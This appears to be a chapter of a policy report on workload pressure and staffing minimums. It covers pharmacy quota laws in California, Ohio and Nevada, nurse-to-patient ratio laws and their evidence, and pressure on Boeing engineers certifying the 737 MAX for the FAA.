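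Speed targets may also fall outside the definition, which concerns how many times someone performs a task rather than how long it takes. AB 1286 partly closed this gap by making it unprofessional conduct to set policies that guarantee prescriptions within a specified time. It exempts guarantees required by law or needed to meet a contract, so a chain that has promised an insurer a fast turnaround could still hold its pharmacists to that promise.

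A companion section lets the board take enforcement action against a chain that breaks the quota ban, unless the chain proves by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that the violation was contrary to its policy. But a chain could prohibit quotas in its handbook while judging its district managers by the number of vaccinations per store. If a manager then gave each pharmacist a quota, the chain would cite the handbook. To answer that defense, the board would need to know how the chain judged the manager.

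### Who decides the staffing

Even without a quota, a pharmacist may have to check 250 prescriptions alone. Most states require a pharmacy to name a pharmacist-in-charge, who oversees its operations and legal compliance, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Pharmacy Leadership and the Law*. In California, the pharmacist-in-charge had no authority over staffing until 2024 (California State Board of Pharmacy, 2024). This put her in Elish's moral crumple zone, because she was responsible for the pharmacy while someone else decided how many people worked there.

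AB 1286 lets the pharmacist-in-charge make staffing decisions to prevent fatigue, distraction and other conditions that interfere with safe practice. If she is away, the pharmacist on duty may adjust staffing to the workload. The law also makes it unprofessional conduct to subvert the pharmacist-in-charge's decisions about adequate staffing.

The owner pays for those decisions. Quarles' *New California Law Affects Pharmacy Operations, Staffing Ratios, And Much More* gives the example of a pharmacist who insists on seven technicians for one shift at a small pharmacy. The board could find the owner guilty of unprofessional conduct for reducing the number. This scenario seems unlikely, because the law lets her set staffing only for safety reasons and the board could ask her for those reasons. A pharmacist whose pay and schedule depend on the chain may be more likely to ask for too little help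 than too much.

AB 1286 also requires large chains to have at least one clerk or technician working only on pharmacy services. The requirement doesn't apply before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m., or at a pharmacy that averages fewer than 75 prescriptions a day and offers no extra services such as vaccinations. The pharmacist on duty can also waive it in writing for specified hours, so a chain that wanted to save on wages would have a reason to press her for a waiver.

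Adding technicians can make the pharmacist's job harder, because she is responsible for their work and they may prepare prescriptions faster than she can check them. California pharmacists can refuse to supervise a second technician if doing so would interfere with their other duties. They must explain the refusal in writing within 24 hours after the schedule is posted, and the employer may not punish them for refusing in good faith.

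For immediate dangers, the law sets out a procedure:

1. A pharmacist tells store management about a condition that presents an immediate risk of death, illness or irreparable harm.
2. Management must take immediate and reasonable steps to resolve it.
3. If the condition persists after 24 hours, the pharmacist must make sure that the board hears about it.
4. The board's executive officer may order the pharmacy to stop the affected operations until the danger has passed, for up to 30 days.

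The pharmacist reports the danger, and the board's executive officer has the power to order a closure. The law's examples of danger are workplace hazards, temperatures that could spoil medicines, and vermin. The list is open-ended, so dangerous understaffing might qualify, but a pharmacist would probably find it harder to prove that she was too tired to check prescriptions safely than to prove that a refrigerator had failed.

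### Ohio's rules and Nevada's abandoned draft

Ohio's rules have prohibited quotas for vaccinations, refill reminders and other services beyond dispensing since May 2024. The rules grew out of a committee on pharmacist workload and several surveys, according to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy (2024). Ohio copied much of California's definition of a quota, but its ban does not cover the number of prescriptions a pharmacist fills.

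Ohio also requires pharmacies to have enough staff to minimize fatigue and to give pharmacists enough time for their professional duties. Pharmacies may not base staffing on prescription volume alone. Of 87 people who gave the Ohio Board of Pharmacy their position on the draft minimum standards, 63 supported them and 13 opposed them. Some commenters wanted a clearer definition of proper staffing, and one complained that the changes were "much too nonspecific" to improve safety. A pharmacist can't easily prove that a pharmacy has broken a rule requiring "sufficient" staff.

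The more concrete protections limit working hours and let pharmacists refuse some work. Pharmacies can't require staff to work more than 13 hours a day, and must allow a 30-minute break to anyone working longer than six hours. Pharmacists may limit vaccinations and other extra services that they judge unsafe to provide. They can also limit access points, provided that patients can still drop off and collect prescriptions during opening hours. This would presumably allow them to close a drive-through lane for an hour. The pharmacy may not punish a pharmacist for using these powers in good faith.

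Ohio sets its own deadline to protect patients. A pharmacy generally has three business days to fill a new prescription, and every late one is a violation that can lead to discipline. The deadline doesn't apply if the pharmacist needs to consult the prescriber, suspects the prescription isn't genuine, or judges that she can't dispense it safely. She can therefore delay the warfarin patient's antibiotic without exposing her employer to a penalty.

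Nevada's regulators tried to replace the word "sufficient" with numbers. The draft in the Nevada State Board of Pharmacy's *Notice of Intent to Act Upon a Regulation* (2026) required at least two pharmacists on days when a pharmacy expected to fill more than 250 prescriptions. Above 500, it required a third pharmacist, mainly for vaccinations and other extra services. The pharmacy had to meet these numbers for at least 75% of the time it was open between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. A pharmacist working alone needed at least one technician or intern, or two if the pharmacy had a drive-through.

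In a pharmacy open from 9 to 9, one pharmacist filling 250 prescriptions has 2.9 minutes for each. At 251, the pharmacy needs a second pharmacist for nine hours, and the time per prescription rises to 5 minutes. By 500, it has fallen to 2.5 minutes. The pharmacy would also have forecast its own prescription count from past sales and trends, so an owner could have saved nine hours of a pharmacist's wages by predicting 250 prescriptions instead of 251.

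The draft never took effect. In June 2026 Governor Joe Lombardo told the board to withdraw it permanently, according to NACDS (2026), the trade association for chain drugstores. He had read an analysis that NACDS commissioned from a consulting group that also does his polling. The group estimated that pharmacies would have to pay at least $39.3 million more in wages and hire more pharmacists than Nevada had available. The board had predicted in its notice that the draft would have little or no economic impact on small businesses or the public.

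NACDS had an obvious interest in a high estimate, but any staffing minimum that made pharmacies add staff would cost money. If a pharmacist costs $150,000 a year, $39.3 million pays for about 260 pharmacists. An estimate that large also implies that many Nevada pharmacies had fewer pharmacists than the board considered safe. The objection about supply is more serious, because a pharmacy that couldn't find a second pharmacist might shorten its hours or turn patients away. The draft exempted rural pharmacies from the requirement for a second and third pharmacist, but city pharmacies can also struggle to hire.

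| | California | Ohio | Nevada's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual quotas | Illegal at chains with 75 or more stores in the state | Illegal for services beyond dispensing | No ban |
| Minimum staff | One clerk or technician at large chains, with exceptions | "Sufficient" staff | Set by prescriptions per day |
| Pharmacist's powers | Make staffing decisions; refuse a second technician | Limit extra services and access points | Limit extra services and access points |
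| Deadline for answering a staffing concern | 24 hours, for immediate dangers only | 14 business days | 72 hours, plus up to 24 to pass it to someone with authority |

### Opioid prescriptions and what a company knew

The US Justice Department sued Walgreens and CVS over opioid prescriptions, alleging that performance metrics and thin staffing led to unlawful dispensing. Both companies disputed the allegations, and Walgreens settled. The alleged link is plausible because suspicious prescriptions take longer to check. A pharmacist who sees the same large dose for several patients of one doctor may have to search the state's prescription database and phone the doctor while other customers wait.

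Federal liability depends partly on what the pharmacist knew. In a case about the Drug Enforcement Administration's use of "red flags", the warning signs of an illegitimate prescription, a federal appeals court ruled that negligence is not enough to make a pharmacist liable. A pharmacist can still be liable for willful blindness, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *Fifth Circuit Limits DEA Use of Red Flags in Pharmacist Liability*. Willful blindness means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirming it.

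This requirement could make it harder to hold anyone responsible for an opioid prescription that a rushed pharmacist approves. If she misses a warning sign because she has two minutes to look, she may be only negligent. Her managers set the workload but never see the prescription. Records of metrics and staffing would help the government if they showed that managers had heard about suspicious prescriptions and still left pharmacists no time to check them. The ruling did not change pharmacists' duties under state law, so a state board can still discipline the pharmacist for carelessness.

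### When the owner answers for a violation

State boards also have to decide whether to discipline the pharmacist, the owner or both. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) publishes a model law that makes the owner and the pharmacist-in-charge jointly responsible for compliance. In 2025 its members resolved to develop better ways of holding both to account. NABP's *Report of the Committee on Law Enforcement/Legislation* (2026) describes the resulting decision tree, which the committee approved that March. It follows an approach called "just culture", which means looking for causes in the workplace as well as in the individual's conduct.

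NABP's *Board of Pharmacy Action Decision Tree Pharmacist in Charge Accountability Evaluation* (2026) has one set of questions about the pharmacist-in-charge and another about the owner, whom it calls the permit holder. The board asks whether the pharmacist broke the rules deliberately, hid the violation or knowingly took a substantial risk. It also considers similar past violations, earlier warnings and whether a reasonably prudent pharmacist could have done the same in similar circumstances. If the work environment contributed significantly to the violation, the board may treat this as a mitigating factor and turn to the questions about the owner.

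Those questions also cover intent, concealment, risk and past violations. Two more concern production pressure directly:

- Is the owner violating the state's laws or rules on pharmacy working conditions?
- Does the owner use prohibited performance metrics, quotas or measured wait times?

Suppose a pharmacist-in-charge in Ohio fails to offer consultations for a month. She has hidden nothing and has twice asked in writing for another technician. Ohio pharmacies must keep such requests and the replies for three years, so the board can check whether the owner ignored her. If the owner also set a vaccination quota, the board has grounds to act against the owner. Its response might range from a warning to revoking the pharmacy's license, and might also include fines.

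The tree extends an earlier one for individual errors, NABP's *Board of Pharmacy Action Decision Tree Pharmacy Personnel Evaluation* (2025), which also allowed the work environment as a mitigating factor. Boards can use the trees but don't have to. The question about quotas is also less effective in a state that has not prohibited any, since an owner there can truthfully answer no.

The tree also suggests that a board consider returning its attention to the pharmacist-in-charge if the owner's policies and procedures support compliance. This is reasonable if the owner provided enough staff and the pharmacist ignored the policies. But a chain can have an excellent consultation policy yet schedule too few people to follow it, so a board would need to read the policy alongside the staffing schedules and the pharmacist's requests for help.

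## Minimum nurse staffing ratios and patient outcomes

Some hospitals already work under the kind of numerical staffing rule that Nevada's pharmacy board had to withdraw. A nurse staffing ratio limits the number of patients per nurse, either for each nurse individually or on average across a ward. California introduced ratios in January 2004, and the Australian state of Queensland did so in 27 public hospitals in July 2016.

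### How a ratio law works

California's regulation, *Nursing Service Staff* (2003), sets the largest number of patients a hospital may assign to one licensed nurse at once. On an ordinary medical or surgical ward, the limit was six at first and fell to five in January 2005. In intensive care it is two. Hospitals may not average the numbers across a ward or over a shift. A nurse counts only while she is caring for patients directly, so the charge nurse, who runs the ward, doesn't count while she is doing paperwork. The limit also applies during breaks, so someone has to relieve a nurse who takes one. The charge nurse may do this.

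The Queensland Government's *Hospital and Health Boards Regulation 2023* (2023) sets a minimum number of nurses for each listed adult ward as a whole. The hospital divides the number of patients on the ward by 4 for the morning and afternoon shifts and by 7 for the night shift, then rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded down. The nurses can share the patients unevenly.

For a ward of 20 patients, Queensland requires at least five nurses during the day and three at night. This minimum applies to the ward as a whole, so one nurse could take two very sick patients while the others take four or five each. California requires at least four nurses day and night, and none of them may have more than five patients at any time. Over three eight-hour shifts, the minimums add up to 13 nurses in Queensland and 12 in California, plus any that California hospitals need to cover breaks.

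Rounding matters on small wards. For a ward of ten patients, a Queensland hospital needs at least two nurses by day (10 ÷ 4 = 2.5) and one at night (10 ÷ 7 = 1.4). With eleven patients, it would need two at night.

California and Queensland both treat the ratio as a minimum. California hospitals must also assess how much care each patient needs and add staff above the ratio accordingly. Queensland hospitals also use a separate workload-planning framework, according to Queensland Health's *Nurse-to-patient ratios*.

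Under California's law, a hospital must plan for routine changes in patient numbers. If an unpredictable emergency changes the numbers, the hospital must show that it acted promptly to maintain the required staffing. Under Queensland's 2016 act on nurse and midwife ratios, the health minister can exempt a hospital service for up to three months and extend the exemption to six, but must publish notice of the exemption.

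California hospitals must record which nurse had which patients on every shift and keep those records for at least a year. According to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022), they have no specific duty to tell the state when they break a ratio, although the state had told them to report an urgent shortage caused by a sudden rise in absences. The fine for breaking a ratio is $15,000 for the first violation and $30,000 for each later one (California Hospital Association, 2025).

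A $15,000 fine for a first violation may not deter a hospital if the state seldom finds out. In a hypothetical case where a nurse costs $800 a shift and the state discovers one understaffed shift in 50, the expected fine is $300, so the hospital saves $500 on average by leaving the shift short. Queensland's 2016 Act sets no fine, but the head of the health department can demand staffing figures from a hospital service and publish them.

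### Deaths and readmissions in Queensland

Queensland paid for an evaluation that began before the law took effect. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared the 27 hospitals that had to meet the ratios with 28 that did not have to but treated similar patients. The researchers linked hospital and death records for 231,902 medical and surgical patients before the law and 257,253 two years after it, and surveyed nurses to measure staffing.

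| Outcome, after adjusting for differences between patients | Hospitals with ratios | Hospitals without ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of dying within 30 days | Fell 11% | Rose 7%, which could be chance |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | Rose 6% |
| Length of stay | Fell, by about 5% more than in the other group | Fell |

*Safe Staffing* (Aiken, 2025), a policy brief in favor of ratios, reports that medical and surgical nurses' workloads fell by nearly one patient on average in hospitals with ratios and stayed the same elsewhere. After the law, the averages were 4.37 patients per nurse with ratios and 5.96 without, according to 2 Minute Medicine, which summarizes medical research.

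This design is stronger than a cross-sectional comparison, which looks at different hospitals at one point in time. Hospitals with more nurses may also have more money, better doctors or healthier patients, and any of these could explain why fewer of their patients die. Comparing each group of hospitals with its own past removes differences that stay constant. The hospitals without ratios then show what would probably have happened anyway:

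change with ratios ÷ change without ratios = 0.89 ÷ 1.07 = 0.83

The odds of death were therefore about 17% lower than if the two groups had followed the same trend. Given the published margins of error, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, part of the gap comes from the rise in the comparison hospitals, and that rise could be due to chance.

Most research on nurse staffing is weaker. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes a review of 35 studies, almost all cross-sectional. *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, a more recent systematic review, reports that 7 of 12 studies linked more registered nurses to fewer deaths and that the effects were typically small.

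Cross-sectional studies can also overstate the effect of staffing. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of eight hospitals in Catalonia, found a 59% lower risk of death among patients whose wards had more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed. Sicker patients need more nursing hours, so their wards are more likely to fall below 90%, and they are also more likely to die. Statistical adjustment may not fully separate the effect of staffing from that of illness severity.

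The Queensland researchers had also compared hospitals at a single point in time before the law (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2020, *Case for hospital nurse-to-patient ratio legislation in Queensland, Australia, hospitals*). Each extra patient per nurse was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of dying in the hospital, according to the slides *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021). When the researchers later followed changes within hospitals, one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of dying within 30 days. The outcomes differ slightly, but a smaller effect would be expected if other differences between hospitals explained some of the earlier association.

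### What could still explain the Queensland result

The government chose which hospitals had to meet the ratios, and their patients were sicker to begin with. McHugh and colleagues had data from only one period before the law, so they could not tell whether deaths had already been falling faster in the 27 hospitals. Something else that improved care in those hospitals between 2016 and 2018 could also have reduced deaths.

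The staffing figures are less reliable than the death records. Only 32% of the nurses surveyed replied before the law and 27% afterwards, and the researchers had reliable staffing measures for 36 of the 55 hospitals. Nurses also knew about the law, which could have affected their answers. The death records did not depend on those answers, and because they covered 30 days, a hospital could not lower its death count by sending dying patients home.

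The improvement was also larger than expected. By the researchers' estimate, a reduction of nearly one patient per nurse should lower the odds of death by about 7%, but the odds fell by 11%, or 17% relative to the other hospitals. The estimate has a wide margin of error, so the true effect of staffing may be larger. Otherwise, something besides the number of nurses helped.

An English study using a different method supports the link between staffing and deaths. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* covered 626,313 admissions at four hospital trusts and compared each ward's staffing with that ward's own average. For each day of below-average registered nurse staffing in the first five days of a stay, the risk of death was 8% higher. Differences between rich and poor hospitals can't easily explain this, although a ward that is short of nurses may have other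 problems that day. Together with the Queensland results, the study is good evidence that adding nurses to thinly staffed wards saves lives, but there is less evidence on whether a limit of four patients per nurse is better than five.

### California and Massachusetts

California's ratios clearly increased staffing. According to Aiken, about half of the state's hospitals already met them, and the rest had to hire. Patients in California now receive two to three hours more registered nursing care per day than patients elsewhere in the country. Hospitals were allowed to fill up to half the required positions with licensed vocational nurses, who have less training, but they did not replace registered nurses with them. They did use fewer assistants, so some of the added nurses probably took over the assistants' work.

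Studies of California's patients have produced conflicting results. Aiken cites two large ones, including one of her own, in which both deaths overall and deaths following a complication fell after staffing improved. Other studies found no improvement in pressure sores or falls, but she suspects they had measurement errors and faulty designs. She may be right about the measurements, because a nurse with fewer patients may find and record more sores, which would hide an improvement. But the favorable studies also have a serious weakness, since nobody had collected baseline figures on staffing and outcomes in all of California's hospitals before 2004.

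*Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* reports that registered nurse hours per patient day on general wards also rose across the United States, by 22.9% from 2004 to 2011. A researcher who looked only at California would credit the ratios with improvements that hospitals in other states were making without them. The evidence that California's law reduced deaths is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it increased staffing.

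A 2014 Massachusetts law limits nurses in intensive care to one or two patients each, depending on how stable the patients are. Researchers compared six academic medical centers in the state with 114 elsewhere and found that the law had changed neither staffing nor patient outcomes. Aiken argues that this was predictable because intensive care units in teaching hospitals were already close to the limit.

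That explanation fits the finding on staffing, and if staffing didn't change, the study can't show whether extra nurses would have helped. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and Aiken acknowledges that nobody published figures on the state's intensive care staffing before the law. It can't be true of all intensive care units, because in New York the number of patients per nurse ranged from 1.8 to 4.3 before a limit of two became law in 2023. Massachusetts' community hospitals, which the study left out, would be a better test. Hospitals may also have failed to comply with the law, and six hospitals are too few to rule out a modest effect on deaths.

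### Cost, shortages and rigid numbers

Nursing unions argue that a hospital under financial pressure will cut nurses unless the law stops it. The California Nurses Association (2025) wants minimum ratios in psychiatric hospitals so that every patient has the same baseline, whoever owns the hospital, with extra staff for patients who need more care. Aiken adds that ratios help hospitals keep nurses. In Queensland, the odds of high burnout fell by 24% in hospitals with ratios and did not change significantly in the others. She also reports that hospital staffing committees and public reporting of staffing, the usual alternatives in the United States, have not reliably improved staffing.

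Opponents, including hospital and nursing-home associations, say that ratios cost too much, that there aren't enough nurses, and that facilities will have to close beds. Researchers estimated that Queensland's ratios prevented 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 days in the hospital. They valued the avoided readmissions and hospital days at about 70 million Australian dollars, more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

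Nearly all of that saving comes from shorter stays, and it is about $2,400 per day if readmissions are ignored. A public hospital with a waiting list will fill the empty bed with another patient, which is valuable but frees no cash to pay the nurses. A hospital that charges by the day would lose income. So the return to society may be good even where the hospital loses money.

The fear that ratios will cause closures has less support. California gave its hospitals no extra money, and Aiken found no evidence that any closed or reduced services because of the ratios. She advocates ratios, and her research group produced much of the evidence in their favor, but widespread closures would probably have been noticed. California's experience may not apply to a remote nursing home with too few applicants to fill its jobs.

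Shortages are a more serious problem, because a ratio gives hospitals a reason to hire nurses but doesn't ensure that enough are available. Victoria, another Australian state, has had ratios since 2000, and Aiken reports a consensus that the ratios attracted nurses to its public hospitals. Yet *Using Behaviour Diagnostics to Identify Enablers and Barriers* describes a large Melbourne health service where a lack of staff led to daily breaches of the ratios. In South Korea, only 63% of larger hospitals met the legal minimum in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*, even though that minimum was low by international standards.

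Fixed ratios are clear but rigid. A twenty-first patient on a California ward requires a fifth nurse, even if all 21 are waiting to go home. Queensland would require five nurses for either 20 or 21 patients. In Oregon, which introduced its ratios in June 2024, emergency department nurses must average no more than four patients over the shift, excluding trauma patients. A nurse may have five at one time if that nurse has three or fewer for at least as long during the same shift. This compromise is fairer to the nurse than a plain average and more flexible than a fixed limit, but someone has to track how many patients each nurse has and for how long.

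### The federal nursing-home rule

In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued a rule with new staffing minimums for nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients. It required a registered nurse on site at all hours and set three daily minimums for each resident: 0.55 hours of registered nursing, 2.45 hours from nurse aides and 3.48 hours of nursing staff in total. A home with 100 residents would have needed an average of 14.5 people on duty around the clock, including at least two registered nurses and ten aides.

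Republican-led states and industry groups, including the American Health Care Association, sued over the Biden-era staffing standards, which they called an existential threat to nursing homes, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025). A federal court in Texas struck down the main provisions in 2025 under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A court in Iowa also struck them down that June. On July 4 Congress barred CMS from enforcing the standards until September 30, 2034.

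CMS then repealed the standards in *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), effective February 2, 2026. Homes went back to the older requirement of a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day and a full-time director of nursing, unless they have a waiver. According to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*, the repeal left in place the 2024 rule's provisions on how homes assess the resources their residents need and on reporting how much Medicaid money goes to staff.

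CMS now argues that a single national standard doesn't account for local labor supply or how sick residents are, and could force rural and tribal nursing homes to close. Its best evidence is a forecast that by 2037 areas outside cities will have 13% fewer registered nurses than they need, compared with 5% fewer in cities. CMS also writes in the notice that authorities project "just 63,720 people working as full-time RNs in 2030", which can't be right. That figure is presumably the size of a shortage, not the whole workforce.

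CMS considered the 2024 rule's exemption process inadequate for these homes. A lower minimum for remote areas would have been another option. CMS never enforced the standards, so we don't know whether homes would have hired more staff, closed or ignored the standards.

Other governments are still adding ratios. South Australia planned to extend its ratios across the state by March 2026, and Oregon's limit for medical and surgical wards was due to tighten from five patients per nurse to four in June 2026. British Columbia introduced ratios in late 2024. Its medical and surgical nurses had averaged five patients each, and the new ratio is four, so an evaluation there has more chance of detecting an effect than the Massachusetts study did. The province's nurses' union commissioned Aiken's research center to evaluate the change, and the center is also evaluating Oregon's law. Neither evaluation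 had results by May 2025.

In California, the dispute over staffing in psychiatric hospitals is partly about which nurses count toward the ratio. In May 2025, the nurses' union asked for at least one registered nurse for every six adult patients. According to a California Hospital Association summary from that December, the state's draft regulations used the same ratio but counted any licensed nurse.

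### Setting a floor for reviewers

Nurses do some of a reviewer's work when they notice that a patient is getting worse or catch other people's mistakes. Before Queensland's law, almost a third of its medical and surgical nurses said they had too few staff to detect early signs of deterioration. But nurses spend most of a shift providing care, so the two hours per patient that a 1:4 ratio allows in an eight-hour shift are no guide to how long a reviewer should spend on an insurance claim. That number has to come from timing careful reviews and applying the staffing formula.

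Ratio laws are more useful as examples of how to write a minimum that managers can't easily evade. The 17 people checking payments in the earlier example would meet a minimum of one reviewer per 71 requests a day. If three of them are supervisors who spend the day in meetings, the other 14 have 86 requests each, although the official ratio hasn't changed. Under a rule like California's, the supervisors would count only while they were reviewing.

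The organization also has to choose which unit of work to count in the ratio. South Korea switched from counting beds to counting patients, and staffing ended up higher in the hospitals that applied the new method than in those that didn't, according to *Improvement in nurse staffing ratios according to policy changes*. Queensland counts each newborn on a postnatal ward as a separate patient. A company that counts batches of payments, rather than individual payments, could double the size of each batch without breaking its ratio.

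Averaging workloads across a team suits review work better than a strict individual limit when hard cases are rare, because one reviewer can spend 22 minutes on a supplier's changed bank details while her colleagues handle the routine payments. But averaging also lets a manager overload one person, so it needs an individual maximum, as in Oregon's emergency departments.

A minimum staffing ratio can also go out of date as the work changes. In California, a committee must check every year whether the hospital's system measures patients' needs accurately, and the hospital has 30 days to correct any problems. At least half the committee's members must be registered nurses who provide direct care. A team whose easy cases have gone to an AI would need the same kind of review, probably more than once a year.

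A minimum staffing level could become a target, as the cap on cervical slides did, but this doesn't seem to have happened in California. According to Aiken, hospitals there that were already above the minimum did not cut back to it, and many added nurses. The duty to staff above the ratio for sicker patients may have helped, as may competition for nurses.

Exceptions need an end date, or a temporary shortage becomes the normal staffing level. A company could easily copy Queensland's six-month limit and its published notices. A company short of finance reviewers can also hold payments until someone has time to check them, while a hospital short of nurses usually can't delay care for the patients already in its beds.

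## Pressure on Boeing engineers who certify for the regulator

An airplane can wait for a safety check, but its manufacturer loses money until the airline takes delivery. In the United States, the manufacturer also employs many of the people who do the checking. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator.

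### How the FAA delegates its work to Boeing

The FAA's name for this arrangement is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Congress first allowed the government to delegate certification work in the 1920s, and Boeing has held an ODA since 2009. In 2024 an expert panel set out the rules in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. In outline, the work goes through these steps:

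1. Boeing's design engineers gather evidence that a design meets the FAA's safety rules.
2. A member of the ODA unit, the group of Boeing employees who act for the FAA, examines the evidence and decides whether the design complies.
3. When Boeing has built an airplane, unit members inspect it and can issue its airworthiness certificate.
4. An FAA team oversees the unit.

A unit member is legally distinct from Boeing while she does this work and must act independently of it. Boeing must give her enough authority for the job and prevent her other duties, or other employees, from interfering. The FAA calls such interference undue pressure. But Boeing still employs her and decides her pay and promotions. She depends directly on the seller, unlike the home inspector in the earlier example, who depended on estate agents who wanted the sale to close.

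The FAA relies on company employees because it doesn't have enough staff to review Boeing's new designs fully, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Boeing's engineers also know the airplanes in detail and work where the company designs and builds them. If the FAA did all the reviews itself, it would have to compete with Boeing for hundreds of experienced engineers, and airlines would probably wait longer for their airplanes.

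### Cost, schedule and simulator training on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines made the airplane less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

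The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff, found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX program's managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called the clock an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that it also reminded staff of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money. After the first flight in 2016, the company gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

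Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to switch their pilots to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive and slow. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the committee's investigation, told colleagues that Boeing advertised the MAX as needing no simulator training in 2014, years before the FAA had decided what training pilots would need. Because of this goal, any new feature that pilots might have to practice was a commercial problem. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading as a cross-check on the ordinary one, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the risk that pilots would need simulator training.

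That June, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasizing it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA as a member of the company's ODA unit, agreed with the plan.

The factory was under schedule pressure too. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 program that the workforce was exhausted and employees were bypassing procedures. He counted 38 unfinished airplanes outside the factory and recommended stopping the line. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop in such conditions. By his account, the program head answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production.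 Pierson's warnings show that even a senior manager could not pause the work without persuading someone who had a schedule to meet. They don't explain why Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor, because he had no part in designing it.

### Who knew about MCAS, and who could have acted

In March 2016, two Boeing executives approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the airplane's stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

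Four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, and the pilot described the result as "catastrophic". The committee's staff found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA about the test. In 2015 a representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative also raised the danger of repeated activation, which later contributed to both crashes. Boeing did not deal with the concerns adequately, and he did not pass them to the FAA.

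Career FAA officials described a different failure, giving examples of FAA managers who sided with Boeing after FAA specialists had judged a design unsafe or noncompliant. One dispute concerned lightning protection on another airplane, the 787.

| Who | Knew about the problem? | Could act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA officials who took MCAS out of the manual | No, they had not heard about the redesign | Yes, they could have refused |
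| Boeing representatives who knew about the 10-second test | Yes | They could have told the FAA, but no rule required it |
| FAA specialists on the 787's lightning protection | Yes | No, their managers could overrule them |

Each of these failures needs a different remedy. The officials who approved the manual had the power to refuse but lacked the facts, so a duty on Boeing to disclose test results would have helped them. The lightning specialists needed the authority to refuse, not more facts, and managers who reversed them should have had to give reasons. Some reversals would still be justified, because a specialist can demand an expensive change that adds little safety.

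The representatives are the hardest group to judge. They had the information and a regulator to report it to. They may have feared for their careers, thought that colleagues had dealt with the problem, or seen no reason to volunteer something the rules didn't require. The committee's documents show schedule pressure and silence in the same program, but they don't show that the pressure caused the silence. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee's staff agreed that some of the representatives' omissions didn't break any.

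The fact that specialists were overruled also weakens the case for simply moving certification into the government. In a draft FAA survey from February 2020, 34% of responding safety staff cited fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report safety issues, and 49% believed the FAA would not address safety concerns. Four years later, FAA staff told the expert panel of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing without consulting the people they overruled, who included Boeing's own unit members. A unit member could therefore resist pressure from Boeing and still be overruled by the FAA, on whose behalf she was acting.

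### What the surveys of unit members measured

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Nearly 40% of 523 employees perceived "potential undue pressure" from managers, such as bullying or coercion, according to Insurance Journal. The House Transportation Committee puts the share at 39% and adds that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents named workload and schedule as major causes, Business Insider reported.

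The word "potential" makes the result hard to interpret. The 39% could include both an inspector whose manager asked twice in one afternoon whether she had finished and one whose manager threatened to replace her. Like the pharmacist surveys, this one can't show how many mistakes the pressure caused. According to Bloomberg, it covered employees working on a range of airliners and did not focus on the MAX. It also left out anyone who chose not to answer.

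More than 80% of respondents were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with excessive pressure. This is compatible with the 29% who worried about consequences, because a representative can trust the company to look into her complaint and still expect her manager to hold it against her.

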